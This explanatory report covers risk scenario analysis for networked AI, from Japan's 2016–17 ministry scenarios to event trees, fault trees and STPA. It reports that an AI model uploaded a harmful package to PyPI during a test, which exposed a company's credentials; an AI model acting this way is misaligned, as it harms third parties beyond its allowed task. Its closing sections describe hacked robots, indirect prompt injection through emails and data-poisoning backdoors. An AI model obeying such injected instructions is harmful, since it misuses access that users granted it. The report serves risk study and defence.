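# Risk scenario analysis for networked AI systems: hacking, data loss, unintended interactions, opacity and loss of control

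## What networked AI is and why its risks are studied through scenarios

Networked AI is artificial intelligence that works over a communication network, such as the internet, and exchanges data or instructions with other systems, some of which may also be AI. A simple example is a chat assistant that runs in a distant data centre. A more complex one is a purchasing program that queries a supplier's sales program, gets a delivery date from a third program and pays through a bank's interface. Such systems can fail in new ways, and records of past accidents are of little help in judging those risks. In risk scenario analysis, analysts describe how a harm could come about in a specific setting, estimate when it might happen, how likely it is and how much damage it would do, and propose a response. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which oversees telecommunications, had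 a group of experts apply this method to networked AI in 2016.

### Definitions

The most exact definitions come from the Conference toward AI Network Society's *Draft AI R&D GUIDELINES for International Discussions* (2017), a non-binding text that an advisory body of the ministry wrote for talks in the G7 and the OECD. AI software, in that text, is software that can change its own outputs or programs while in use, by learning or by other methods. An AI system is any system with AI software as a component, so a robot and a cloud service can both qualify. AI networking is the linking of AI systems, over the internet or other communication networks, to each other or to other types of system. An AI network is the set of linked systems that results. (Japanese documents from 2016 have the longer term "AI network system".)

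The definition of AI software covers even a language model whose internal values stay fixed after training, because the drafters counted inference from data and interaction with the surroundings among the "other methods". The output of such a model still changes with the text or sensor reading it receives.

The 2017 document does not define "agent", a word that has since become common. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, other software or other AI systems. Once an agent uses a tool across a network, it is part of an AI network as the 2017 document uses the term, even if it is the only AI system there.

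### What connection changes

Osamu Sudoh, a University of Tokyo professor who chaired the ministry's work on AI networking, said in an opening address (須藤, *開会の辞*, 2017) that the risks of an AI system without a network connection do not usually spread at once beyond its location. Those of a networked system can immediately spread over long distances, and especially across national borders. For example, a faulty warehouse robot with no connection damages one warehouse, but if ten thousand robots take instructions from one cloud service, a fault in that service can reach all of them within seconds, in every country where the maker has sold them. Sudoh added that links between systems and network effects (a service becoming more valuable as more people join it) increase both the benefits and the risks.

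This is why the ministry's experts studied the network rather than the single machine. *報告書２０１７（案）* (2017), a draft report by the same conference under its Japanese name, ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議, gives the same two reasons: connection makes effects larger and lets them spread at once.

Connecting AI systems also means that each developer knows only part of the combined system. Under the 2017 guidelines, developers should watch for unintended events that arise when their systems work with others, and should coordinate their risk controls. Suppose one firm makes a booking agent, a second runs the payment service and a third supplies the language model inside both. Each firm can test its own part, but none has the others' code and logs, and the full combination may first run when a customer uses it. The number of possible pairs grows from 45 with ten systems to 4,950 with a hundred, and larger groups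 and software updates add further combinations.

*ＡＩネットワーク化の影響・リスクの評価* (城山, 2017) lists "systemic risk" among the issues that AI networking raises. In banking, the term means the danger that trouble in one part brings down the whole system. The author, Hideaki Shiroyama, is a public policy scholar who led the conference's committee on impact and risk.

Connection also offers some protection. A developer can remotely monitor, repair or disconnect a connected system, whereas an isolated system with a defect may keep running. The guidelines recommend checking that these remote measures work.

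### The four stages of AI networking

*ＡＩネットワーク化が拓く智連社会（ＷＩＮＳ）* (2016) divides the growth of AI networking into four stages. It is the interim report of the ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議, a study conference of the ministry's experts that preceded Shiroyama's committee. The examples below are from the present day.

1. A single AI system works over a network without coordinating with other AI systems. A translation app that sends a photograph of a menu to a server and returns the text is an example.
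2. Several AI systems form a network and coordinate with each other. In software work, one agent may now divide a job among others, so that one writes code, another tests it and another reviews the result.
3. AI networks that include sensors and actuators (devices that produce movement or other physical effects) link up with the human brain or body and extend what a person can do. Brain implants in clinical trials, which let paralysed people produce speech through software trained on their neural signals, are an early form.
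4. AI networks reach into every part of society, and people live among them much as they live among roads and power lines. Nothing yet matches this in full. The nearest thing is perhaps a city where navigation services, driverless taxis and delivery platforms all steer traffic, so that even a resident who uses none of them travels among their effects.

ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 noted in 2017 that, despite the numbering, the third stage need not come after the second, because linking to the body is a different kind of change from linking machines to each other. The interim report also calls the progression continuous and its timing provisional.

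Agents that call other agents have reached the second stage. The experts of 2016 expected that, over the medium to long term, AI systems would appear that could bring together several others with different specialised abilities. This describes the coordinating agent in the software example fairly well. They also expected AI systems to automatically exchange and combine what they had learned. This describes today's agents less well, because they mostly pass each other messages and files. An agent that uses only a calendar and a database is, strictly speaking, still at the first stage, because no second AI system takes part. In practice, the boundary is unclear, because a search engine or spam filter that an agent connects to may well contain AI of its own.

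### The conference of 2016 and its successor

In June 2015 a ministry study group recommended that the government examine the effects and risks of increasingly intelligent information technology. The ministry's policy research institute convened a study conference to do this in February 2016. Sudoh chaired it, and its members included computer scientists, engineers, philosophers, lawyers and economists. The conference's original title referred to "ICT intelligentization". At the first meeting, the members decided that the linking of AI systems was the central change, and they formally renamed the conference at the next.

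The interim report followed on 15 April. Two weeks later, the Japanese minister Sanae Takaichi proposed international talks on principles for AI development at a meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu, and the other governments agreed. Report 2016, ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議's *ＡＩネットワーク化の影響とリスク* (2016), came out on 20 June and contains the first worked risk scenarios. All of the scenarios concern robots, which the conference's members expected to spread soon. The members described the scenarios as trial examples to be extended and revised.

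The Conference toward AI Network Society took over on 31 October 2016, with executives from companies such as NEC, Fujitsu, IBM Japan and Google joining the academics. It still used scenarios to study risks. 総務省's *ＡＩネットワーク化が社会・経済にもたらす影響とリスクの評価について* (2016) records that by December the secretariat had planned to assess risks through scenarios of concrete uses, alongside the drafting of the guidelines for developers.

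### Two groups of risk

In the interim report, ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 divided the risks of AI networking into two groups. The first has four types of functional risk, in which an AI network does not work as it should. The second has six types of risk to rights and interests, in which the network harms something that the law protects. The table gives the stage at which the conference expected each type to appear.

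| Type of risk | What could go wrong | Expected from |
|---|---|---|
| *Functional risks* | | |
| Security | Hacking and cyberattacks, including attacks that nobody notices | Stage 1 |
| Communication network | Unintended events among many different AI systems; network faults; leaks, data loss and outages in the cloud | Stage 2 |
| Opacification | Algorithms become so opaque that people cannot control the system properly | Stage 1 |
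| Loss of control | A system runs out of control and people cannot restrain it | Stage 4 |
| *Risks to rights and interests* | | |
| Accidents | Self-driving cars or robots cause harm through their own decisions | Stage 1 |
| Crime | Criminals use AI-based malware or autonomous weapons | Stage 1 |
| Consumers and other users | Poor use of AI harms consumers, young people or the elderly | Stage 1 |
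| Privacy and personal data | People lose control of their data; AI infers their beliefs, health or future behaviour | Stage 1 |
| Human dignity and autonomy | Hidden manipulation of people's decisions | Stage 3 |
| Democracy and government | Manipulation of voting; unclear responsibility when states govern with AI | Stage 4 |

The conference expected several first-stage risks, including those involving security, accidents, crime and privacy, to grow at the second stage because many AI systems would then interact in complicated ways. It expected privacy risks to grow again at the third stage, when machines could read signals from the brain.

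The division is useful mainly because the two groups call for different remedies. Engineers can reduce functional risks through design and testing, while risks to rights also need legislators and courts. The conference acknowledged that the groups overlap, since a crash, for example, is both a malfunction and an injury. Within the functional group, opacification and loss of control both leave people unable to direct the system, but in different ways. The conference also presented the ten types as examples, so a real harm may fit none of them.

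### Why scenarios

The argument for scenarios begins with the way engineers ordinarily measure risk. 大岩 (2026), in *AIエージェント時代の品質と安全*, a presentation by a researcher at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), describes it as the expected total of the damage. If a system can fail in n ways, and failure i has probability pᵢ and would cause damage dᵢ, the risk is

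R = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ.

The formula works well for house fires because insurers have long records from which to estimate every p and d. It works badly for a new technology. If the probability of one failure could lie anywhere between one in ten thousand and one in ten, its contribution to R could also vary a thousandfold. The sum also leaves out any failure that nobody has thought of.

Risk assessment depends on predicting the future, and people usually predict from experience. Advanced technologies create new risks faster than experience accumulates, so the likelihood and scale of harm are often hard or impossible to estimate. In its interim report, ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 drew on Japanese work in administrative law to apply this reasoning to AI. It separated predictable risks, such as accidents with self-driving cars and drones, from uncertain ones, such as humanity losing control of AI networks.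 For the uncertain risks, it recommended imagining several scenarios and preparing for each. The scenarios were meant to help people respond quickly and flexibly when something went wrong, and they didn't have to be accurate forecasts.

The ministry's discussion paper for the first meeting in February, 総務省情報通信政策研究所's *ＩＣＴインテリジェント化のリスク* (2016), already includes the ten types and the point about missing experience, but it proposes only to prevent uncertain risks as far as possible. The last step, recommending scenarios, was added in April, and the members credited it to an interview with Shiroyama.

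They had also considered the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, which calls for preventive action against serious or irreversible harm even without scientific proof. They noted the objection, raised by critics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that preventing one risk can create another. A ban on remote updates, for instance, would close a path for attackers but leave known defects unrepaired. Scenarios let people examine that trade-off in a concrete case, though they do not remove it.

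Ten years later, experience is still lacking in some areas. At an AIST workshop in August 2026, a group discussed AI robots that do housework, cook or give care in the same rooms as people. AIST's *フィジカルAIの品質管理* (2026), the group's summary, notes that nobody has yet listed the hazards. Existing checks miss indirect dangers, such as the sharp edges of a plate the robot has broken, and benchmarks test one task at a time. This is one working group's judgement, not a survey, but it closely matches the situation in 2016. There is also reason to expect such gaps to continue. According to 大岩, both the nature of bugs and the reason a program works at all have changed in software whose logic no programmer has written out.

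A harder objection is that scenarios may distort people's sense of how likely a risk is, without supplying the missing probability. The interim report warns that lay people tend to overestimate risks that come easily to mind, and a well-told scenario makes a risk come to mind more easily. The report also calls for regular revision as data accumulate, but this is only a partial remedy because people most need scenarios for the risks with the least data.

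Scenario analysis can correct how a risk is classified. In April, ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 had placed loss of control at the fourth stage, with highly autonomous networks in mind. In June, after working through scenarios involving particular robots and cars, it concluded that people could lose control of a single device much earlier, and that this smaller danger needed prompt attention. It based this conclusion on the scenarios, without waiting for accident data.

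## How a risk scenario is built

The scenarios that changed the experts' minds about loss of control came from a trial that focused on robots. ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 chose robots because they are physical objects, which makes it fairly easy to imagine where people will use them and what could go wrong. Its members included both traditional robots, which have sensors, a control system and motors in one machine, and groups of separate devices moved by a control system elsewhere on a network. They wrote 20 scenarios using one template, eight about functional risks and twelve about rights and interests.

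### The template of 2016

The template is a table with nine columns. The first gives the type of risk, from the conference's list of ten, and the second briefly describes what happens. The description has to refer to a concrete use, such as "attackers hack a robot and use it as a stepping stone to other systems", rather than something as general as "security risk".

The next three columns rate the risk's timing, likelihood and damage. Timing is given as a stage of AI networking or a decade, likelihood runs from low to high, and damage runs from small to large. An analyst who cannot predict one of these is supposed to write that down instead of guessing. The sixth column lists secondary risks, which are set off by the first. The conference's example is an attack on a self-driving car that leads to a crash.

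The last three columns cover the response, which the conference divided into assessment, management and communication, as risk specialists commonly do. The assessment column lists what somebody still has to investigate, such as how vulnerable a robot's software is, so the ratings beside it are provisional. For management, the conference wanted analysts to establish who is responsible for the risk and who benefits from the system, find the cause, make improvements and keep reviewing them. Communication meant deciding whom to tell and how, explaining the incident and the countermeasures, publishing a plan for improvement and sharing the scenario with the public.

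The entries are much less detailed than this programme. In five of the eight functional scenarios, the communication column repeats the same phrase about sharing information on the incident and explaining the response. The table below lists those eight scenarios as ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 rated them, without the three response columns.

| Type | What happens | Stage | Likelihood | Damage | Secondary risks |
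|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Attackers hack a robot, use it as a stepping stone, leak data or operate it | 1 | High | Medium | Privacy, crime |
| Security | Attackers hack the cloud or other AI network behind the robots | 2 | High | Large | Privacy, consumers, crime |
| Communication network | Delays or outages make a robot stop or behave unexpectedly | 1 | High | Medium | Security, loss of control, accidents |
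| Communication network | Modules link up in ways nobody planned, and a robot behaves unexpectedly | 2 | Low | Large | Security, loss of control, accidents |
| Opacification | A poor interface makes it hard to check why a robot acted | 1 | High | Small | Security, loss of control, accidents |
| Opacification | Several AI systems jointly operate a robot, and the reasons for its actions become a black box | 2 | Medium | Large | Security, loss of control, accidents |
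| Loss of control | Attackers hijack a robot's firmware (its built-in software) or send it a false update | 1 | Low | Large | No replacement until repair; spread to other robots |
| Loss of control | A self-driving car fails, and the driver is too out of practice to take over | 1 (2020s) | Medium | Medium | Accidents, loss of transport |

The hacked-cloud scenario shows how a full row works. Attackers break into the cloud service that a group of robots depends on, then steal information or take control of the robots. The conference expected this from stage 2, rated its likelihood as high and its damage as large, and thought it could lead to privacy breaches, consumer harm and further crime. The assessment would cover the effects of a leak and the weak points in the cloud's security. For management, the conference recommended logs that let investigators reconstruct the attack, a search for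 vulnerabilities and, where necessary, a repeat of the integration tests, which run several components together. The last column has the standard phrase about informing people. The row lists no one as responsible for any of these steps.

The row also leaves accidents and loss of control out of its secondary risks, even though attackers who can operate robots can hurt people with them. Both appear in a similar scenario about rescue robots, written six months later by the Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' secretariat for the successor conference.

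All three scenarios at stage 2 are rated as causing large damage, compared with one of the five at stage 1. This fits the conference's view that connection makes harm bigger. None of these eight scenarios is rated "uncertain", although the interim report had recommended scenarios above all for uncertain risks. Four of the twelve scenarios about rights have that rating. For example, the conference declined to rate how likely someone was to commit a crime by remotely controlling another person through an AI linked to that person's brain. It also declined to rate the damage from a robot replica of a dead person, because any answer would involve a value judgement.

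The secondary risks are perhaps the most useful addition, because they link separate dangers into chains. For example, an outage can lead to loss of control, which can lead to an accident. However, the template has no place for the likelihood of each step, so a reader cannot tell whether one leads to the next nearly every time or once in a thousand cases.

### Risk as a set of triplets

The core of the template is much older than networked AI. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a "set of triplets". Both were risk analysts who worked on nuclear power plants. In their notation, the risk of doing something is

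R = {⟨s₁, p₁, x₁⟩, ⟨s₂, p₂, x₂⟩, …, ⟨s_N, p_N, x_N⟩}.

In each triplet, sᵢ is a scenario (what can happen), pᵢ is its likelihood, and xᵢ is its consequence (how bad it would be).

A set keeps the scenarios separate, whereas the sum of probability times damage that 大岩 described merges them into one number. In an invented example, a robot operator faces three possible events in a year, at most one of which will occur. A minor fault has a probability of 0.10 and would cost €10,000. A data leak has a probability of 0.03 and would cost €1 million. A serious injury has a probability of 0.01 and would cost €10 million. The expected loss is €1,000 + €30,000 + €100,000 = €131,000 a year. A certain loss of €131,000 every year would give the same total, but a small firm might survive that and still be ruined by a single €10 million injury claim.

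To keep this information, Kaplan and Garrick ordered the scenarios by damage and added up the probabilities, starting with the worst scenario. In the example, the chance of losing at least €10 million is 0.01, the chance of losing at least €1 million is 0.04, and the chance of losing at least €10,000 is 0.14. Plotted on a graph, these figures form a risk curve.

The 2016 template contains all three parts of the triplet and adds timing, secondary risks and a response, which make it more useful to a ministry or company that has to decide what to do. Its gaps are mostly quantitative. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, distinguishes analyses that produce numbers from qualitative assessments that produce adjectives, such as a "small" risk. The conference used adjectives and gave no unit for likelihood, so "high" could mean that a typical robot will probably be attacked this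 year, or that an attack will probably happen somewhere in Japan within ten years.

The rows also overlap. An attacker who takes over a robot through a false update has carried out a hack and caused a loss of control, so the same event could count in two rows. Replacing the adjectives with probabilities and adding them up would therefore give too high a total for the events on the list, and would leave out every event not on it. Kaplan and Garrick dealt with such omissions by extending their definition to include a category for all the scenarios the analyst had not listed. The conference did not try to judge how much danger lay outside its list.

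A less obvious omission is which version of each story the analyst should rate, since some are worse than others. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment* distinguishes a reference scenario, which represents a group of likely accidents, from a worst-case scenario, which has the worst consequences that are physically possible. Between them is the worst credible scenario, the most harmful one that a reasonable person would still consider plausible. For the hacked cloud, the reference scenario might be a theft of camera recordings, and the worst credible one might be attackers moving robots in several hundred homes in one evening. In the worst case, every connected robot would injure someone at once. The conference's rating of "large" could apply to any of these, and two analysts who disagreed about it might be thinking of different versions.

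### From a list of types to a search for scenarios

The conference started from its ten types of risk and looked for robot examples of each, producing two scenarios per type. Every type is covered, but the list is a poor guide to where the dangers are concentrated, because a type with twenty serious possibilities gets the same space as a type with two. Engineers have developed more systematic ways to search for dangers.

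**Event trees** start with something that goes wrong and follow it forwards. The analyst lists the safeguards in the order in which they should act, and splits the path at each one according to whether it works. Imagine a company whose cloud service controls care robots in people's homes. All the figures here are invented. A successful attack on the cloud happens with a probability of 0.10 a year. The monitoring software misses half of such attacks. If it detects one, staff disconnect the robots. If it misses one, there is still a safe-stop function that halts any robot that moves strangely, and it fails in 0.2 of cases. The probability that attackers can go on moving the robots is then

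0.10 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01 a year,

or about once in a hundred years.

This calculation has a hidden weakness. The company measured the 0.2 in tests on ordinary days, whereas the tree needs the probability that the stop fails when an attack has already got past the monitoring. If the monitoring and the stop function run on the same server, an attacker who has silenced one has probably reached the other as well. Suppose that the stop then fails in 0.8 of undetected attacks. The result is

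0.10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04 a year,

or about once in 25 years.

| Path after a successful attack | Separate servers | Shared server |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects it; staff disconnect the robots | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Monitoring misses it; the stop works | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Monitoring misses it; the stop fails | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The risk is four times as high, although attacks are no more frequent and the monitoring is no worse. The company can also use the tree to choose a remedy. Halving the number of successful attacks while keeping the shared server would reduce the risk from 0.04 to 0.02. Moving the stop function to a separate device in each robot would bring it back to about 0.01. In the 2016 table, both versions of the company would have the same row and ratings.

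**Fault trees** run in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with the harm and asks what could have brought it about. Causes that must occur together go under an AND gate, and causes that are each enough on their own go under an OR gate. In the example, let A be a successful attack, M a fault in the monitoring, T a fault in the stop function, and S the attacker's control of the shared server. The monitoring fails if M or S occurs, and the stop fails if T or S occurs. Attackers can therefore go on moving the robots if

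A AND (M OR S) AND (T OR S),

which simplifies to

A AND (S OR (M AND T)).

The smallest combinations of faults that produce the harm, which engineers call minimal cut sets, are {A, M, T} and {A, S} here. An attack has to coincide with two other faults if the servers are separate, but if the server is shared, the attack and control of that one machine are enough. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail at once because of something they share. A fault tree helps expose such cases because the shared part appears on more than one branch. However, it works only for harms that the analyst has thought of, and it becomes hard to draw when the connections between systems keep changing.

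**System-Theoretic Process Analysis** (STPA) is a method for analysing accidents that can happen even when every component works as its maker intended. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it and described it with John Thomas in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). The analyst first decides which losses to prevent and which states of the system could lead to them. The analyst then diagrams who or what controls each part of the system, including people, and what feedback the controllers receive. The last two steps are to look for unsafe control actions and then for reasons they might occur.

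A control action, such as the "stop" command for a robot that lifts patients out of bed, can be unsafe in four ways. The command may be missing when the arm presses on someone's chest. It may arrive halfway through a lift and leave the patient hanging. It may come two seconds late because of a slow connection. Or the robot may hold the stop too briefly and start moving again before a nurse has reached the bed. In the event tree, the stop function could only work or fail, so a stop that left the patient hanging would have counted as a success.

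STPA suits the conference's scenario of modules that link up in unplanned ways, since there may be no broken part to put in a fault tree. But it produces no probabilities, so a team can end up with hundreds of unsafe control actions and still need another way to decide which to deal with first.

**EBIOS Risk Manager** builds its scenarios around an attacker. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published this version of the method in 2018 as a series of five workshops. Participants first define what they need to protect and which basic security rules already apply. They then pair possible attackers with aims. For the care robots, a criminal gang might want a ransom, while a violent former partner might want to watch one particular home. Participants next write strategic scenarios, which trace a route through the organisation's partners, such as the firm that maintains the robots. Operational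 scenarios then give the technical steps, such as a false email to a technician, a stolen password and a malicious update. In the final workshop, participants choose countermeasures.

The 2022 edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 27005 also describes an event-based approach, which starts from the sources of risk and their aims, and an asset-based approach, which starts from particular equipment or data and their weaknesses. The 2016 hacking scenarios include neither an attacker nor a motive. Both affect likelihood, because attackers choose targets and adapt to defences. The gang in the example will look for the robot company with the worst security, while the former partner will keep trying the same company.

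None of these methods helps much with a service that does not exist yet. The Nomura Research Institute, a consultancy, compared three starting points for this problem in a paper for the successor conference in November 2016. Starting from the state of the network at each stage works well for describing technical matters but leaves out much else. Starting from existing services gives concrete examples, but there are few of them and they tend to steer the discussion. The institute proposed the third option, which is to assume a series of changes in technology and in what the public and companies would accept. It acknowledged that it had no evidence to cite for such assumptions.

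Their illustration was a convenience store. At first, it has automatic tills and robots, but staff still order the goods. Later, the system links transport, sales and records so that it can adjust to sudden changes in demand, while people supervise and approve. Robots then take over conversations with customers, and staff step in remotely in an emergency. Finally, a "concierge robot" handles every kind of purchase, and customers trust its advice. An analyst could apply the other methods to each version of the store. For the second version, for instance, the analyst could ask what happens when the ordering system receives a false report of high demand and the supervisor approves the order out of habit.

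### From robots to services in the 2017 report

The successor conference moved on from single robots to whole services, but the secretariat's December 2016 paper still used the original template, this time for rescue work after a disaster. Comparing the two lists shows how much a rating depends on the setting. Hacked robots, network delays and hijacked firmware keep their likelihoods from the earlier list, but the damage from hacked robots and network delays rises from medium to large. A household robot that stops during an outage is usually a nuisance, but a rescue robot may stop while someone is lying under rubble.

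The paper also compares the same service before and after its AI systems are connected. Before connection, a navigation system finds a route and a drone looks for survivors, each on its own. After connection, the drone directs the rescue robots, and other systems match supplies to shelters. The paper rates the likelihood of loss of control as low in the first scenario, where someone hijacks a robot's firmware. It rates the likelihood as medium in the second, where an AI engine stops and systems that nobody expected to depend on it stop too. Because the events differ, the two ratings do not measure the effect of connection alone.

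ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 kept the comparison in Report 2017 but changed the template. There were two groups of scenarios, for which Tsuchiya (2018), in *Towards AI Network Society*, gives the ministry's English names. The "preliminary assessment" took the developer's point of view and covered ten uses:

- disaster response
- transportation (vehicles)
- health
- education and human resource development
- retail and logistics
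- manufacturing and maintenance
- agriculture
- finance (loans)
- public works and infrastructure
- living

The "assessment by use field" was based on the user's point of view. It divided society into twelve fields, and the conference began with town development, health and products.

The new tables list benefits beside risks. In the disaster scenario, a victim's phone analyses their location and vital signs and calls for help. The benefit is an earlier rescue, and the risk is that a wrong inference prevents the call. Once the systems work together, they can continuously reassign rescuers, vehicles and supplies across the whole area. But people who do not use AI may then be dropped from the rescue list or moved down it without good reason. A system that keeps demanding too much for its own users may also disrupt distribution for everyone else. The proposed responses include limits on acceptable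 prediction errors, conditions under which an AI system may decide on its own, and regular talks between the organisations involved before any disaster.

The scenarios for town development have an extra column for the resulting damage. In one, the police, data suppliers, public bodies and self-driving cars exchange traffic information, but the exchange malfunctions. Signals fail or the system sends cars along the wrong routes, causing accidents and new traffic jams. In another, smart electricity meters detect which homes are empty so that automatic patrol cars can watch them. Poor coordination sends several cars to one street and leaves other empty homes with little protection. These scenarios describe operating problems much more specifically than "a robot behaves unexpectedly" did.

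Under the conference's rule for inclusion, a scenario could cover a risk that AI creates or increases, or one that AI reduces if the remaining accidents could still be fairly large or widespread. Self-driving cars therefore stay in the analysis even if they crash less often than human drivers.

The published examples no longer have low, medium and high ratings. The conference also decided not to list security, opacification and loss of control separately for each use, because these risks are common to all of them. 総務省 followed much the same policy in its later field assessments and stressed that common risks were more important because they were common. This is a reasonable way to avoid repetition, but a general note about hacking cannot record that the same hack can do more damage in one place than in another, as in the case of the rescue robots. The 2017 tables describe services more fully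 than the 2016 tables, but they are less helpful for deciding which danger to tackle first.

### Scenarios as a duty for AI developers

Scenarios of this general kind have been part of the rules for the largest AI models in Europe since July 2025, when the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it meets its obligations under the EU's AI Act. The safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market or on matters such as public safety, and can spread widely through the products that use the model.

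Signatories must identify a model's systemic risks and develop appropriate scenarios for each. They decide how many scenarios they need and how detailed these should be. The systemic risks always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code also lists interactions with other AI models and systems as a possible source of risk, which is also a concern of the Japanese experts.

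Starting from these scenarios, the company works out how the model could lead to the harm, a step called risk modelling, and estimates the probability and severity. The estimate may be a number, a score or a verbal rating. The main change from 2016 is that under the Code each developer writes scenarios about its own model, whereas a public panel wrote the Japanese scenarios as examples for everyone. The developer knows far more about the model than a panel could, but it has a commercial interest in the result and may know little about the other systems to which customers will connect the model.

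To estimate risk numerically, Barrett, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They divided each attack into steps and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. Human experts, and language models playing the part of experts, made these estimates starting from AI systems' scores on hacking tests. The researchers then ran many simulations with values drawn from the range of estimates, which gives a spread of possible results instead of a single figure.

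This is close to what Kaplan and Garrick had in mind, with uncertainty included. The numbers are still largely judgements, and a test score is only indirect evidence of what a criminal could do against a real company. But another expert can see which step a figure belongs to and argue for a different figure, which is hard to do when a cell contains only the word "high". The method is easier to apply to attacks than to accidents between AI systems, because security specialists have catalogued the usual steps of an attack from many past cases. No comparable catalogue exists for the ways a booking agent, a payment service and a language model might misinterpret one another's output.

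## Hacking of AI systems and of the networks they depend on

Hacking has a longer record than other failures of networked AI. ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 rated both of its 2016 security scenarios as highly likely. It expected medium damage if attackers hacked a single robot and large damage if they hacked the cloud service behind many robots. Attackers can also use a hacked robot to attack another machine, so that the attack seems to come from the robot's owner.

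### One robot or the cloud behind many

An invented example shows why the ratings differ. A company has 1,000 robots, and each has a 0.01 probability of falling to an attacker in a given year. If the attacks are independent, the company loses ten robots in an average year, and the chance of losing more than 30 is below one in a million. If the robots are secure but attackers have a 0.01 probability of taking over the cloud each year, the average loss is still ten robots a year. But most years pass without loss, and about once a century the attackers get all 1,000 robots at once, leaving none to take over the work.

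The cloud also holds more data than any one robot, including recordings and account details from every customer. A robot's owner can do little to protect that data, since a strong password at home doesn't secure a server that somebody else runs.

In March 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported an undocumented remote-access service in the Go1, a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree. Anyone with the service's management key could connect to any Go1 that was online, look through its cameras and move it. About 1,900 robots had connected to the service at some time. Unitree said that hackers had illegally obtained the key to a third party's cloud service, and it shut the service down.

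In September the same researchers disclosed a flaw in newer Unitree models, including the Go2 robot dog and the G1 humanoid. Owners connect these robots to Wi-Fi over a Bluetooth link, and every robot protected that link with the same secret key, so an attacker within radio range could take full control. A hijacked robot could then automatically find and take over other Unitree robots nearby. Makris and Finisterre demonstrated the flaw but did not report any criminal use of it. Unitree later said that it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them.

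This flaw casts doubt on the "medium" rating for a hacked robot, because robots that share a key are not independent risks. ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 partly recognized this. In the discussion after its tables, it concluded that security failures, accidents and loss of control could spread from one robot to others through the network, and that somebody had to deal with such chains across the whole network. Yet the row for the hacked robot lists only privacy and crime as secondary risks.

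The 2016 list includes a robot dog scenario under consumer risks. The owner does not install an update, a remote-control virus infects the dog, and the result is a burglary or a data leak. ＡＩネットワーク化検討会議 rated this as highly likely, with medium damage, and recommended automatic updates and a way to stop or disconnect an infected robot. A careful owner would have been safe in this scenario but not in the Unitree case, where the robot was vulnerable from the factory.

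### Suppliers, connecting software and training data

Attackers can also reach a well-defended organisation through the software and services it buys. In 2026, unauthorised users got into Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with restricted access. Tom's Hardware traces this to a breach at LiteLLM, whose software connects programs to different language models. It reports that this breach led to another at Mercor, which handles data for AI developers, and that the Mercor breach exposed Anthropic.

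Public software registries are another such route. Programmers routinely download ready-made packages from them, such as Python packages from PyPI. During a cybersecurity test in 2026, an Anthropic model uploaded a harmful package to PyPI. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, stresses that the model never contacted the 15 affected systems and had no information about them. The systems downloaded the package during routine operation. One belonged to a security company whose scanner installs packages to check them for malware. The scanner ran the code, which sent out the company's credentials. Limiting which machines the model could log in to would not have protected any of these systems.

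The software that connects AI to other systems has its own flaws. Many assistants use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI to outside tools and data that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of vulnerabilities in products built on the protocol. In controlled experiments, its researchers got past security checks in software from Amazon Web Services. They did not report a breach of Anthropic's systems. By late November 2026, suppliers had released fixes for the five flaws that Alt Security had made public, but many of the dozens it had disclosed privately remained unfixed.

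Attackers can target a model before it is trained by planting documents in the text it will learn from. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this on models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal values a model learns). They added documents to the training text that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever they met a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Large models would be hard to poison if an attacker had to supply a fixed share of the text, but anyone with a few websites could publish 250 documents. The experiment tested only a harmless behaviour, so it does not show how many documents a dangerous one would need.

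### Instructions hidden in what an AI system reads

An attacker can sometimes misuse an AI system without breaking into anything, by hiding instructions in content the system will read while working for somebody else, such as a web page, an email or a calendar entry. Kai Greshake and colleagues described this attack in 2023 and named it indirect prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's emails, and one email tells the assistant to forward the user's invoices to a stranger. If the assistant obeys, it uses access that the user legitimately gave it.

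Ordinary software once had a similar problem. A shop's website might use a name typed in by a visitor to look up a customer's orders in a database. Attackers typed database commands instead of a name, and carelessly written websites ran them. Programmers found a reliable fix by sending the command and the name to the database separately. The database then treats anything sent as the name as plain text, even if it looks like a command to delete everything.

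Language models have no equivalent of those two channels. The developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of text fragments, and the model computes its answer from the whole sequence. Developers can mark which part is which and train the model to ignore commands in the parts marked as data. Unlike the database's design, this does not make it impossible for the model to follow such commands, only less likely. Some tasks also require the model to take instructions from data, as when a user tells an assistant to "do what my manager asks in this email". The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers might never fully eliminate the problem, and advised them to limit the damage from a successful attack.

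Stolen data is a typical result of hacking an AI system. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Labs disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. A single email from outside could make Copilot send internal information to the attacker without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers were affected.

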